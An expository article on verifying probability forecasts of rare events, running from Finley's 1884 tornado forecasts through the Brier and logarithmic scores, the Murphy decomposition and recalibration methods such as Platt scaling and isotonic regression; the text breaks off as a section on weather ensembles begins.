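# Calibration and skill in probability forecasts of rare catastrophic events

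## What it means for a probability forecast to be calibrated and to have skill

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, such as a 30% chance of rain tomorrow or a 1% chance that a dam fails within the year. Forecasters are calibrated when events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, events they give a 60% chance happen about 60% of the time, and so on. Skill is a separate measure of how much their forecasts improve on the forecast anyone could give without studying the case, usually the event's long-run frequency.

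A forecaster can be calibrated without having skill, or can know a great deal about what is coming and still give badly calibrated probabilities. The difference is easiest to overlook with rare events, because anyone can be right nearly every time by predicting that the event won't happen. Forecast verification, the discipline of checking forecasts against outcomes, began in 1884 with a dispute over this point.

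### Finley's tornado forecasts

In the spring of 1884, Sergeant John Park Finley of the US Army Signal Corps tried to forecast tornadoes in 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes his method. Twice a day, he used the latest surface weather map to judge whether conditions in each district were favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes over the following hours, usually eight. When he checked the results, he treated "favourable" as a forecast of a tornado and counted it as correct if a funnel cloud had passed clearly inside the district in that time. His information came from some 800 reporting stations, which he admitted were too few for the territory, and not all the reports were in when he wrote. Some of his false alarms may therefore have been tornadoes that nobody reported.

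| | Tornado occurred | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 (hits) | 72 (false alarms) | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 (misses) | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right on 2,708 of 2,803 occasions, or 96.6%. Within weeks, in August 1884, a letter writer in *Science* pointed out that an "ignoramus in tornado studies" could forecast no tornadoes all season and still average 95% (reprinted in Ebert and Milne, 2022, *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*). In September the geologist G. K. Gilbert calculated from Finley's own figures that a forecast of "no tornado" every time would have been right on 2,752 occasions, or 98.2%.

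Gilbert found that Finley's forecasts had some skill, because they produced more hits than chance would. Tornadoes occurred on 51 of the 2,803 occasions, so 100 random tornado forecasts should produce 100 × 51/2,803, or about 1.8 hits. Finley had 28, some 15 times as many. To turn this into a score, Gilbert subtracted the 1.8 hits expected by chance from both the 28 hits and the 123 occasions on which Finley forecast a tornado or one occurred, then divided the first result by the second. That gives 26.2/121.2, or 0.216, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfection.

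Two months later the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a different measure, now known as the Peirce score:

Peirce score = hits / (hits + misses) − false alarms / (false alarms + correct forecasts of no event)

For Finley this is 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.549 − 0.026, or about 0.52. The first fraction is the hit rate, the share of tornadoes that he forecast. The second is the false-alarm rate, the share of tornado-free occasions on which he forecast one. Peirce derived this measure by imagining that an infallible forecaster had made some fraction *i* of the forecasts and that a guesser, who forecast tornadoes at random with frequency *r*, had made the rest. The hit rate would then be *i* + (1 − *i*)*r* and the false-alarm rate (1 − *i*)*r*, so their difference is *i*. Finley's table is what one would expect if the infallible forecaster had made 52% of the forecasts and the guesser the other 48%.

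Finley's tornado forecasts score above zero on both Gilbert's and Peirce's measures, while always forecasting "no tornado" scores exactly zero. His forecasts therefore had skill, but he was wrong to measure it by the percentage that were correct. Specialists still disagree about which score suits rare events best.

He also lost information by counting "favourable" as a definite yes. A tornado followed 28% of his "favourable" forecasts and 0.9% of his "unfavourable" ones, so the two words are naturally read as a higher and a lower probability.

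### Calibration and discrimination

An event's base rate is its long-run frequency, which meteorologists call climatology. In Finley's table it is 51/2,803, or 1.8%. A forecaster with no other information would do well to give that probability every time.

*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) defines a forecaster as calibrated if, for every probability *p* the forecaster states, the event happens on 100·*p* percent of those occasions. If a weather service announces a 10% chance of rain on 200 days, it should rain on about 20 of them. The condition applies to a collection of forecasts. A single 10% forecast followed by rain shows very little, since rain should follow one such forecast in ten.

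Analysts usually check calibration with a reliability diagram. They group forecasts by stated probability and plot how often the event happened in each group against that probability. Calibrated forecasts lie along the diagonal. If it rained on 30 of the 50 days with an 80% forecast, the point for that group is at 60%, below the diagonal, which means the forecaster's stated probabilities were too high.

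Discrimination is measured by grouping forecasts by outcome and comparing those issued before events with those issued before non-events. Suppose a forecaster gave a 70% and a 30% chance of rain on two days when it rained, and 40%, 20% and 10% on three days that stayed dry. The average forecast was 50% before rain and 23% before dry weather, so the forecaster could tell the two apart to some degree.

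The table shows 28 hits and 72 false alarms for Finley's tornado forecasts, so the odds that one of them would be a hit were well under even. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian research centre, mistakenly puts those odds at roughly 45 to 1. The 45 is an odds ratio, which means that the odds of a tornado were about 45 times higher after a "tornado" forecast than after a "no tornado" forecast. It measures how well Finley separated the two cases, but not how likely a single warning was to be right.

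For forecasts that take many values, the standard graph of discrimination is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Treating every forecast at or above a chosen threshold as a warning gives a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, which make one point on a graph with the hit rate on the vertical axis and the false-alarm rate on the horizontal. Lowering the threshold step by step traces out the curve. In the five-day example, a threshold of 70% gives a warning on one of the two rainy days and none of the three dry days, while a threshold of 30% gives a warning on both rainy days and one dry day. *Verification of the NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center solar flare forecast (1998-2024)* (2025) notes that the curve's greatest height above the diagonal is the Peirce score at the best threshold, though it calls the score the true skill statistic.

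The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen event received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen non-event, with ties counting half. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (2026) explains the measure this way for the onset of the rains. The five days contain six pairs of an event and a non-event. The 70% forecast is higher than the forecasts for all three dry days, and the 30% forecast is higher than two of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Finley's forecasts, which were of only two kinds, have an AUC of 0.76.

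This calculation uses only the order of the probabilities, not their size. Halving all five forecasts would leave the AUC at 0.83, even though the forecaster would then be claiming that rain was half as likely.

### Scoring a probability

Calibration and discrimination are separate diagnoses. To rank forecasters overall one needs a score that responds to both, and two are in common use.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950, is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast of rain scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not.

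The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better here too. With natural logarithms, if it rains, a 70% forecast of rain scores 0.36 and a 1% forecast scores 4.6. A forecaster who gave the outcome a probability of zero scores infinity, and their average score stays infinite however well they forecast afterwards.

Both are proper scoring rules. Under a proper rule, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe; under a strictly proper one, any other number gives a worse expected score. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) cites a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy that already contained the idea. Someone who believes that rain has a 30% chance expects a Brier score of 0.21 from saying 30% and 0.25 from saying 10%. If the score used the absolute difference, which looks as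 reasonable as the squared difference, the expected penalty would be 0.42 for saying 30% and 0.30 for saying 0%, so the forecaster would do best by calling the rain impossible. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei, 2024) discusses this conflict between honesty and a good score as the forecaster's dilemma.

Finley's percentage correct is a proper score, but not a strictly proper one. A forecaster who believes an event has a 1% chance gets the same score by forecasting 40%, because both numbers are below 50%. Nearly every honest forecast of a rare event is below 50%, so the measure is close to useless for such events.

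The Brier and logarithmic scores can also disagree, most sharply at very low probabilities. If an event has a true chance of 1% and a forecaster says 0.1%, the error raises the expected Brier score by less than 1% but the expected logarithmic score by about 25%. Dimitriadis and colleagues report that, in forecasts of solar flares for 2016 and 2017, the Korean Space Weather Agency had a slightly better Brier score (0.184) than Trinity College Dublin (0.193), but its logarithmic score was infinite. They also quote the economist Reinhard Selten, who thought it unacceptable to treat small differences between small probabilities so seriously. His objection has some force for everyday rain but much less for disasters, where the difference between a chance of 1% and 0.1% may decide whether anyone should prepare.

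A raw score means little until one knows how hard the forecasting was. *Forecast verification*, a guide that a working group of the World Meteorological Organization maintains, warns that the rarer an event is, the easier it becomes to get a good Brier score without any real skill. On Finley's 2,803 occasions a constant forecast of 1.8% has a Brier score of 0.018, which looks superb beside the 0.25 that one gets by always saying 50%. The remedy is a skill score:

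Brier skill score = 1 − (Brier score of the forecasts) / (Brier score of the reference forecast)

The reference forecast is usually the base rate. A perfect forecaster scores 1, one who matches the reference scores 0, and one who does worse scores below 0.

Finley's scores depend heavily on the probabilities assigned to his calls. If "tornado" means 100% and "no tornado" means 0%, his Brier score is 95/2,803, or 0.034, and his skill score is about −0.9. If the same calls mean 28% and 0.9%, they separate the occasions with tornadoes from those without equally well, but the Brier score falls to 0.0153 and the skill score rises to 0.14. This second pair of scores is slightly too favorable because the 28% and 0.9% come from the same outcomes used to test them.

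### Two extreme forecasters

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without discriminating at all between events and non-events. Suppose an event happens on 10 of 100 occasions, and she forecasts 10% every time. Her forecasts are calibrated because the event happens on 10% of the occasions when she says 10%. But they are the same before events and non-events, so her AUC is 0.5. Her Brier score is 0.09, the same as that of the base rate, so her skill score is zero.

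Her colleague says 60% before every one of the 10 events and 40% before every one of the 90 non-events. His AUC is 1, and anyone who knew his habit could read "60%" as "certain" and "40%" as "impossible". Taken at face value, though, his forecasts are badly miscalibrated, because events follow 100% of his 60% forecasts and none of his 40% forecasts. Each forecast has a squared error of 0.16, so his Brier skill score is 1 − 0.16/0.09, or −0.78. This is worse than her score, even though she knows only the average rate of events.

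This reversal happens because the events are rare. If the base rate were 50%, the reference score would be 0.25 and his skill score a respectable 0.36. He scores worse than a constant base-rate forecast once events make up less than a fifth of the occasions, and at Finley's 1.8% he would score far worse.

Real forecasters sit between these two. Milder versions of both are common enough in medicine for *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) to warn that a model may rank patients correctly but overstate everyone's risk, or give accurate average risks but fail to separate the patients who fall ill from those who do not.

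### What people mean by skill

With 50% as the threshold for a warning, the forecaster who says 60% before every event and 40% otherwise would get a perfect score on the "true skill statistic" but a negative Brier skill score. Both results can hold because "skill" has a different meaning in each name. The true skill statistic, which is Peirce's score, measures discrimination, while the Brier skill score compares overall accuracy with that of a reference forecast.

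"Skill" can also mean a person's ability, as shown in a track record. Murphy reads Gilbert's 1884 phrase "skill in inference" in roughly this way, and contrasts it with the current meaning, accuracy relative to a standard. A track record must also be compared with a standard to show ability. Someone who forecasts clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season will get an excellent average score without demonstrating any ability.

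From here on, "skill" means improvement in a score over a simple reference forecast, usually the base rate. The term does not cover discrimination, or a person's past results, which are called a "track record".

Even in this sense, the amount of skill depends on the choice of reference. The meteorologist H. H. Clayton complained in 1889 that Gilbert had used as his reference the frequency of events in the same period as the forecasts. Nobody in March 1884 could have known that tornadoes would occur on 1.8% of the occasions for which Finley made forecasts that spring. Murphy agrees with Clayton that such a reference understates skill, since it gives forecasters no credit for predicting that a season will be unusual.

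### Why rarity matters

Ebert and Milne follow the convention that an event is rare when its base rate is below 5%. The first difficulty with rare events is that there are few to learn from. Finley made 2,803 forecasts, but his hit rate is based on only 51 tornadoes. If five of his 28 hits had been misses, his Peirce score would have dropped from 0.52 to 0.42, whereas five more false alarms would have lowered it by only 0.002. Tornadoes at least come every spring, while an event with a 1% chance each year has a better than one-in-three chance of not happening at all in a century.

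The other difficulty is how large the loss can be when no warning is given. In 1890 a writer named Nichols argued that a probability too low to justify an ordinary weather prediction might still justify a tornado warning, because the size of the potential loss matters as well as its likelihood. If protection costs *C* and prevents a loss of *L*, it pays to act whenever the probability exceeds *C*/*L*. A district that can take shelter for $1,000 and thereby avoid a $50,000 loss should act on any probability above 2%.

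At those prices, someone who knew only the base rate of 1.8% would never shelter, and the 51 tornadoes would cost $2.55 million. Sheltering on every occasion would cost $2.8 million. Sheltering only when Finley forecast a tornado would cost $1.25 million, made up of $100,000 for his 100 warnings and $1.15 million for the 23 tornadoes he missed. His forecasts would therefore have cut the cost of never sheltering by about half, even though they were right less often than a constant forecast of "no tornado".

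The same calculations show why calibration at low probabilities deserves attention. Suppose people in a district take shelter whenever the forecast probability is at least 2%. They will shelter whether the forecast is 28% or the true 35%, but a forecast of 1% when the true probability is 3% will leave them in the open when they should have taken shelter.

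## What recalibration can and cannot change

Suppose a flood agency finds that floods followed only 5% of its 20% forecasts. It can keep its methods and publish "5%" whenever its forecasters would have said "20%". This is recalibration, which replaces each stated probability with a value that depends only on that probability. Recalibration requires a record of past forecasts and outcomes, but no new river gauges or better understanding of floods.

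Recalibration can make forecasts that scored worse than the base rate score better than it, but it does not improve the agency's ability to tell which weeks will bring a flood. Separating the Brier score into its components shows why.

### Splitting the Brier score

Take a set of forecasts that use only a few different values, and group them by value. In any one group, let *p* be the stated probability and *o* the share of occasions on which the event happened. A share *o* of the group's forecasts have a squared error of (1 − *p*)² and the rest have a squared error of *p*², so the group's average Brier score is

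*o*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *o*)*p*² = (*p* − *o*)² + *o*(1 − *o*)

Multiplying out both sides confirms that they are equal. The term (*p* − *o*)² is the penalty for stating the wrong probability for the group, and it is zero when the forecaster says *o*. The term *o*(1 − *o*) does not depend on the forecast.

Now average over all the groups, counting each in proportion to its size. If *b* is the base rate, the average of *o* is *b*, and the average of *o*² exceeds *b*² by the average of (*o* − *b*)². The average of *o*(1 − *o*) is therefore *b*(1 − *b*) minus the average of (*o* − *b*)², which gives

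Brier score = *b*(1 − *b*) − average of (*o* − *b*)² + average of (*p* − *o*)²

or, in words,

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + miscalibration

Uncertainty is the score of someone who always forecasts the base rate. It depends on how common the event is, and forecasters cannot change it. Resolution measures how much the event's frequency varies across forecast values. Miscalibration is the average squared distance between the points of the reliability diagram and its diagonal.

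Murphy, the historian of the Finley affair, published this split in 1973, though Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, trace similar ideas back to 1963. Dividing by the uncertainty gives a formula for skill:

Brier skill score = (resolution − miscalibration) / uncertainty

Forecasters therefore have skill only if their resolution exceeds their miscalibration. In *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, Gneiting and Resin (2022) apply the same ratio to forecasts of quantities, where it generalises the *R*² of regression.

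Finley's tornado forecasts show how much can depend on miscalibration. His two calls sort the occasions into the same two groups whatever probabilities they stand for, so the uncertainty stays at 0.0179 and the resolution at 0.0025. If the calls mean 100% and 0%, their miscalibration is 0.0186, more than seven times the resolution, which is why their skill score was about −0.9. If they mean 28% and 0.9%, they have no miscalibration, and the skill score is the 0.14 found earlier.

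The split also shows which faults matter. Each day, banks have to forecast a loss that they should exceed on only 1% of days. Dimitriadis and Puke compared methods of making this forecast for a US stock-index future between 2008 and 2022. A model that used price movements within the day had a better (lower) average score, 4.02, than a crude method that took its forecast directly from the previous 250 trading days, which scored 5.11. But a standard calibration test rejected the model and passed the crude method.

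For this score, the model had a miscalibration of 0.27 and a resolution of 1.83, against 0.08 and 0.54 for the crude method. Regulators who rely on calibration tests may therefore reject the more informative forecast for miscalibration that recalibration could correct, and accept a forecast whose main fault is low resolution, which recalibration could not improve.

### Information lost before the forecaster states a number

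Resolution can be low because the evidence contains little information about future events, or because the forecaster's probabilities don't reflect the information it does contain. Murphy's decomposition doesn't distinguish between these causes.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty*, separate the two causes. For each case, let *s* be the stated probability, *q* the chance of the event given all the evidence, and *c* the frequency of the event among all cases with the same stated probability. In the Brier version of their result,

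expected score = average of (*s* − *c*)² + average of (*c* − *q*)² + average of *q*(1 − *q*)

The average of (*s* − *c*)² is miscalibration, as before. The average of (*c* − *q*)² measures how much the true chances differ among cases where the forecaster gave the same probability, which is the information lost between the evidence and the stated number. The average of *q*(1 − *q*) is the uncertainty that remains given the evidence. The last two terms add up to Murphy's uncertainty minus his resolution.

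Their example has two equally common kinds of case, one with a 90% chance of the event and the other with a 10% chance. A forecaster who could tell them apart says 50% every time. Half of all cases end in the event, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, and a reliability diagram would show a single point on the diagonal. The expected Brier score is 0.25. Of this, 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 is the uncertainty that remains when the kind of case is known. The other 0.16 is lost information, calculated as (0.5 − 0.9)² for one kind and (0.5 − 0.1)² for the other. Nearly two-thirds of the score is therefore due to information that the forecaster had but did not use.

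The result holds for every proper score. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) already extended Murphy's split to all strictly proper scores, and Charpentier and Fernandes Machado do the same for their own split. The expected extra penalty for stating one probability when another is true generalizes and replaces the squared distance. With the logarithmic score, the forecaster who always says 50% has an expected score of 0.69, of which 0.37 is lost information.

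Analysts can estimate miscalibration and resolution from a long enough record of forecasts and outcomes, but to measure lost information they must also know *q*. They can know it in a simulation, but elsewhere they have to use a stronger model as a stand-in for the true chances, and their answer is only as good as that model. The uncertainty that remains also depends on the evidence available. With a denser network of weather stations, Finley might have been able to divide his "favourable" districts into some with a high chance of a tornado and some with almost none.

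### Why recalibration leaves the ranking unchanged

A recalibration function *g* is strictly increasing if *g*(*p*₁) > *g*(*p*₂) whenever *p*₁ > *p*₂. Such a function cannot change the AUC. The AUC depends only on whether the event in each pair of an event and a non-event received a higher, lower or equal forecast, and *g* preserves that order.

Recalibrating with a strictly increasing function *g* also leaves the ROC curve unchanged. The occasions with a forecast of at least *t* before recalibration are exactly those with a forecast of at least *g*(*t*) afterwards. Users can therefore still issue the same sets of warnings, with the same hit rates and false-alarm rates, by changing the threshold from *t* to *g*(*t*). For this reason, *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) describes such measures as assessing *potential* predictive ability. Users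 can realise that potential only if they know what the forecast values mean.

It is just as easy to prove that recalibration cannot recover lost information, and here *g* can be any function at all. Cases with the same stated probability get the same recalibrated probability, since *g* has nothing else to go on. If the event's frequency among them is *c*, their expected Brier score after recalibration is

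(*g*(*p*) − *c*)² + *c*(1 − *c*)

The choice of *g* affects only (*g*(*p*) − *c*)², which is zero when *g*(*p*) = *c*. The penalty for lost information is part of *c*(1 − *c*), which does not depend on *g*. If a forecaster always says 50%, *g* can change 50% to any other number, but it must give the same number to cases with a 90% chance and cases with a 10% chance.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado tested recalibration in a simulation where they knew the exact probability of the event, which depended on two variables. Recalibration brought miscalibration close to zero but left the information loss essentially unchanged. A model that used both variables lost much less information than a model that used one, and rounding the forecasts to a few values increased the loss.

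What recalibration can achieve depends on how well the model already ranks cases. Menon, Jiang and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss*, prove that if a model ranks all cases in the exact order of their true probabilities, calibrating it is enough to recover those probabilities. Calibration cannot do this when the ranking is poor. Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *proxymate*, a guide to the checks Meta runs on stand-in measurements, recommend recalibrating a model whose probabilities are miscalibrated, but retraining or replacing one that discriminates poorly.

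### A worked example with 100,000 forecasts

Suppose the flood agency has made 100,000 forecasts, each for one river in one week. It gave a 20% chance of flooding 1,000 times and a 1% chance 99,000 times, and 50 floods occurred in each group. The base rate is 100 in 100,000, or 0.1%. Floods followed 5% of the 20% forecasts and about 0.05% of the 1% forecasts, so the agency overstated the risk in both groups.

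| | As stated (20% and 1%) | Recalibrated (5% and 0.05%) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty (millionths) | 999 | 999 |
| Resolution (millionths) | 24 | 24 |
| Miscalibration (millionths) | 314 | 0 |
| Brier score (millionths) | 1,289 | 975 |
| Brier skill score | −0.29 | +0.02 |
| Logarithmic skill score | −0.92 | +0.21 |
| AUC | 0.745 | 0.745 |

Before recalibration, the agency has negative skill because it does worse than someone who says 0.1% every time. Afterwards it does slightly better than that person, so its skill is positive. Its discrimination has not changed, because it still gives the higher forecast before half of the floods and on about 1% of the occasions without a flood.

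An AUC of 0.745 can accompany a skill score of only 0.02 because the AUC does not depend on how rare floods are. The Brier score depends on how close each forecast came to the outcome (1 for a flood, 0 for none), and even the agency's higher forecast is only 5% once corrected. The resolution of the agency's forecasts is 2.4% of the uncertainty, so no recalibration could raise their Brier skill score above 0.024.

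Recalibration can still improve decisions. Suppose that protecting a town costs $500 and prevents a loss of $100,000, so protection is worthwhile when the probability of a flood is above 0.5%. Officials who trust the original forecasts will protect the town on all 100,000 occasions and spend $50 million, because even a forecast of "1%" is above the threshold. If they use the recalibrated forecasts, they will act 1,000 times, spend $500,000, and lose $5 million in the 50 floods they don't prepare for. The total is $5.5 million, compared with $10 million if they never act.

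Recalibration changes a decision only if the old and new probabilities fall on opposite sides of the user's threshold. If it lowers forecasts of 20% and 1% to 5% and 0.05%, officials whose threshold is 2% gain nothing, because they would still act on the first forecast and not on the second. Only users with thresholds between 0.05% and 1% or between 5% and 20% would decide differently.

Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend making this comparison at every threshold at once with a Murphy diagram, which plots a user's average loss against the probability at which that user acts. The area under the curve is the Brier score, so the Brier score is an average over users whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The logarithmic score gives much more weight to thresholds close to 0 or 1, which is why the same recalibrated flood forecasts have more than eight times as much skill by the logarithmic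 score as by the Brier score. An even spread of thresholds is hard to defend for disasters that are worth preparing for at a probability of 1 in 1,000.

### Platt scaling

The example had only two forecast values and plenty of cases, so one could find the right corrections by counting. Most forecasters and nearly all statistical models use many values, some of them only once, so an analyst has to assume something about the shape of *g* before estimating it from past cases.

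Platt scaling, which John Platt introduced in 1999, assumes an S-shaped curve:

*g*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*ax* + *b*))

Here *x* is the model's output and *b* is an intercept (not the base rate). The analyst finds the *a* and *b* that give the best logarithmic score on cases not used to build the model, then applies the curve to every new forecast. If *a* is positive, the curve is strictly increasing, so the AUC does not change.

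When the model's outputs are already probabilities, their log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), are often a sensible choice for *x*. For the flood forecasts, *a* = 1.45 and *b* = −0.94 turn 20% into 5% and 1% into 0.05%. The negative *b* lowers both forecasts, and because *a* is greater than 1, the curve also moves them further apart in log-odds. The agency had overstated the risk overall but understated how much it differed between its 20% and 1% forecasts.

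Platt scaling estimates only two numbers, so it needs fairly little data, but the curve shape it assumes may be wrong. For instance, if a model's forecasts are too high around 1% and too low around 30%, fitting the curve may require leaving some error at one in order to reduce it at the other.

### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression requires only that a higher forecast never receive a lower recalibrated probability than a lower forecast does. Among all functions that satisfy this condition, it finds the one with the smallest squared error on past cases.

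A simple algorithm called pool adjacent violators recalibrates the forecasts. It sorts the past forecasts from lowest to highest and first gives each a value of 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't. Whenever a value is followed by a lower one, the algorithm pools the two cases and gives both their average. If that average is lower than the value before it, the algorithm pools again. It stops when no value is lower than the one before it.

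The five days of rain forecasts used earlier to explain the AUC are an example. From lowest to highest, the forecasts were 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 70%, and the outcomes were dry, dry, rain, dry and rain. With rain as 1 and dry as 0, the starting values are 0, 0, 1, 0, 1. Only the third and fourth are out of order, so the algorithm replaces both with their average, ½, which gives 0, 0, ½, ½, 1. Future forecasts of 30% or 40% become 50%, and a forecast of 70% becomes 100%.

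This solution is also the best non-decreasing one under every other proper score. In a 2020 paper, Dimitriadis and colleagues used that property to solve a problem with Murphy's split, which is exact only when forecasts take a limited number of values. When forecasts take more values, analysts have to sort them into bins, and the results can depend heavily on the bins chosen. For 86 daily forecasts of rain at Niamey, Niger, the reliability diagram changed drastically when the number of bins went from 9 to 10 or 11.

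The CORP method uses isotonic regression to choose the bins and splits the score into three parts. Miscalibration is the score of the original forecasts minus the score of the recalibrated ones. Uncertainty is the score of the base rate, and resolution is that score minus the score of the recalibrated forecasts. The European weather centre's model forecast rain at Niamey with too much confidence. Isotonic regression changed every probability between 17% and 38% to 12.5%, and every probability between 40% and 81% to 48%.

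Isotonic regression can change the AUC because it is non-decreasing but not strictly increasing, and its long flat stretches tie forecasts that used to differ. In the five-day example, one rainy day had a 30% forecast and one dry day had a 40% forecast, so that pair counted as a failure. After pooling, the two forecasts are tied and the pair counts as half a success, which raises the AUC from 5/6 (0.83) to 5.5/6 (0.92).

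Berta, Bach and Jordan (2023), in *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression*, prove that isotonic regression never lowers the AUC on the cases used for fitting. The new ROC curve is the convex hull of the old one, so straight lines replace any dents and the rest of the curve is unchanged.

That guarantee does not extend to new cases. If a dent was an accident of the sample, as it may have been, the pooled forecasts really did differ and tying them discards a useful distinction. In *The Manokhin Probability Matrix*, Manokhin (2026) tested Venn-Abers calibration, a method built on isotonic regression, on 30 prediction tasks and found that AUC fell by 0.6% to 0.7% on average for three widely used models. An analyst who cares about ranking can avoid this small loss by using the original forecasts to break the ties, as Menon and colleagues suggest.

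### Learning a correction from few events

The flood agency had 100,000 forecasts and 100 floods to learn from. If it had made only 1,000 forecasts, with the same habits and on the same rivers, it would have said "20%" about ten times. Floods follow 5% of such forecasts, so there is a 60% chance that none would have followed any of those ten. Isotonic regression would then give "20%" and "1%" the same probability, and the agency's AUC on future forecasts would fall from 0.745 to 0.5. If one flood did follow, "20%" would become 10%, which is twice the true figure, and no other result from ten cases would have given the correct 5% either.

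Isotonic regression is especially unreliable at the two ends of the scale. Menon and colleagues point out that if the highest past forecast preceded an event, every future forecast at least as high becomes 100%. Similarly, every forecast lower than the lowest one that preceded an event becomes 0%. When events are rare, most forecasts on record may be that low. The agency would then call floods impossible because none had yet followed such a low forecast, and a single flood after such a forecast would make its logarithmic score infinite.

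Berta and colleagues avoid the infinite score by adding imaginary cases to each pool, a technique called Laplace smoothing. One extra flood and one extra non-flood would change 0 out of 3,000 into 1 out of 3,002, or 0.03%. But the 0.03% comes entirely from the imaginary flood. If the analyst had added a tenth of a flood instead, the probability would have been about a tenth as large.

Platt scaling is steadier than isotonic regression, but it also has trouble with rare events. It is a form of logistic regression, and Menon and colleagues cite evidence that logistic regression gives biased probabilities in small samples, and that the bias grows as the numbers of events and non-events become more unequal. Dimitriadis and Puke prefer a fitted straight line to isotonic regression for estimating miscalibration, partly because isotonic regression tends to overfit. Darmon and colleagues similarly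 recommend isotonic regression only for larger samples.

Recalibration can make forecasts worse even when events are fairly common. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado tried it on a standard set of German loan records. In a single random division of the data, it improved the logarithmic score of a logistic regression from 0.73 to 0.55. Over 100 random divisions, however, the average score worsened from 0.565 to 0.640, and it also worsened for the other three methods they tested. The Brier scores hardly changed. This would be expected if the fitted curves went too close to 0 and 1 at the ends, where the logarithmic score penalizes errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. The results do not contradict their theorem that the ideal recalibration never makes a proper score worse, because the theorem applies to the true frequencies rather than to estimates of them.

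Whether recalibration helps depends largely on how badly calibrated the forecasts were. In Manokhin's comparison, recalibration improved the logarithmic score of XGBoost, an overconfident method, by more than 10% on average. It made the logarithmic and Brier scores of CatBoost, a similar method that was already fairly well calibrated, about 2% worse, because there was little error to remove and the correction introduced new error.

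The same comparison of 21 methods included one that always forecasts the base rate. It ranked first for calibration and last for discrimination.

### Corrections that do change discrimination

The proof that recalibration does not change the AUC assumes that the recalibrated probability is a strictly increasing function of the original forecast alone. Isotonic regression violates this assumption when it creates ties, and three other kinds of correction also violate it.

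Some functions change the order of the forecasts, which can raise the AUC. If a forecaster says 0% before every event and 100% before every non-event, her AUC is 0, the worst possible, but replacing each forecast *p* with 1 − *p* raises it to 1. Reordering can also help in less extreme cases, such as when events follow forecasts of 10% more often than forecasts of 20%. *Heterogeneous Calibration* (2022) proves that ranking forecasts by how often events actually follow them gives an ROC curve at least as high at every point as that of any other function of the forecast.

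This correction adds no information to the forecasts of the forecaster who had everything backwards. Her resolution was already as high as it could be, because resolution depends on how she sorted the cases, not on the probabilities she gave them. The AUC did not reflect this. In practice, such reversals are more often due to chance than to a real pattern, particularly when events are few, and Dimitriadis and colleagues note that practitioners routinely dismiss them as artefacts. That is a good reason to rule them out in advance, as isotonic regression does.

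Corrections that differ by group or place do add information. Suppose a weather service gives a 10% chance of heavy snow on 1,000 days in the mountains and 1,000 days on the coast, and heavy snow falls on 150 of the mountain days and 50 of the coastal days. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated as a whole but have an AUC of 0.5. Separate corrections would change them to 15% in the mountains and 5% on the coast, and the AUC would rise to 0.64.

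All of that improvement comes from knowing the forecast's location. Within the mountains, the service still gives the same forecast every day, so the AUC there is still 0.5 and the forecasts don't help a village tell which days will bring snow. The overall AUC can therefore be misleading about how much such a correction helps any one place. Correcting each group separately also leaves fewer events for estimating each correction. If 100 events are spread over 20 regions, each correction is based on an average of five.

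A correction can also bring in new predictors, sometimes without appearing to. Weather services often derive probabilities from an ensemble, a set of model runs from slightly different starting points. Suppose one run in ten exceeds 30°C on each of two days, so the forecast probability of exceeding 30°C is 10% on both. The other nine runs give 29°C on the first day and 20°C on the second. If the model is known to run 2°C too cold, adding 2°C to every run raises the first day's forecast to 100% and leaves the second day's at 10%.

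No function of the probability could have done that, since both days started at 10%. The correction used the temperatures themselves, which contain information that is lost when a forecaster reports only the share of runs above 30°C. *Skill of data based predictions versus dynamical models* (2013) reports that correcting ensemble forecasts for unusual temperatures improved their ROC curves, and explains that this happened because the correction altered the ensemble rather than the probabilities and varied with the season. Pooling several people's forecasts can raise discrimination for a similar reason, since each person may know something the others do not.

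## Whether post-processed weather forecasts discriminate better

Weather services correct their forecasts every day and soon learn what happened, so they have the best evidence on whether a correction improves discrimination as well as calibration. Recalibration alone relabels the probabilities without changing how cases are ranked. Discrimination should therefore improve only when a correction adds information, such as terrain, forecasts for neighbouring places, other weather variables or a second model.

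Studies published between 2013 and 2026 support the claim about relabelling. The evidence on adding information is more mixed, because some corrections used many extra variables and still ranked cases no better. The studies also use different measures, with some reporting the resolution component of the Brier score and others reporting ROC curves or the AUC.

### Why raw ensembles are biased and too narrow

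A raw ensemble is an uncorrected one, and the raw probability of an event is the share of the ensemble's runs in which the event happens.

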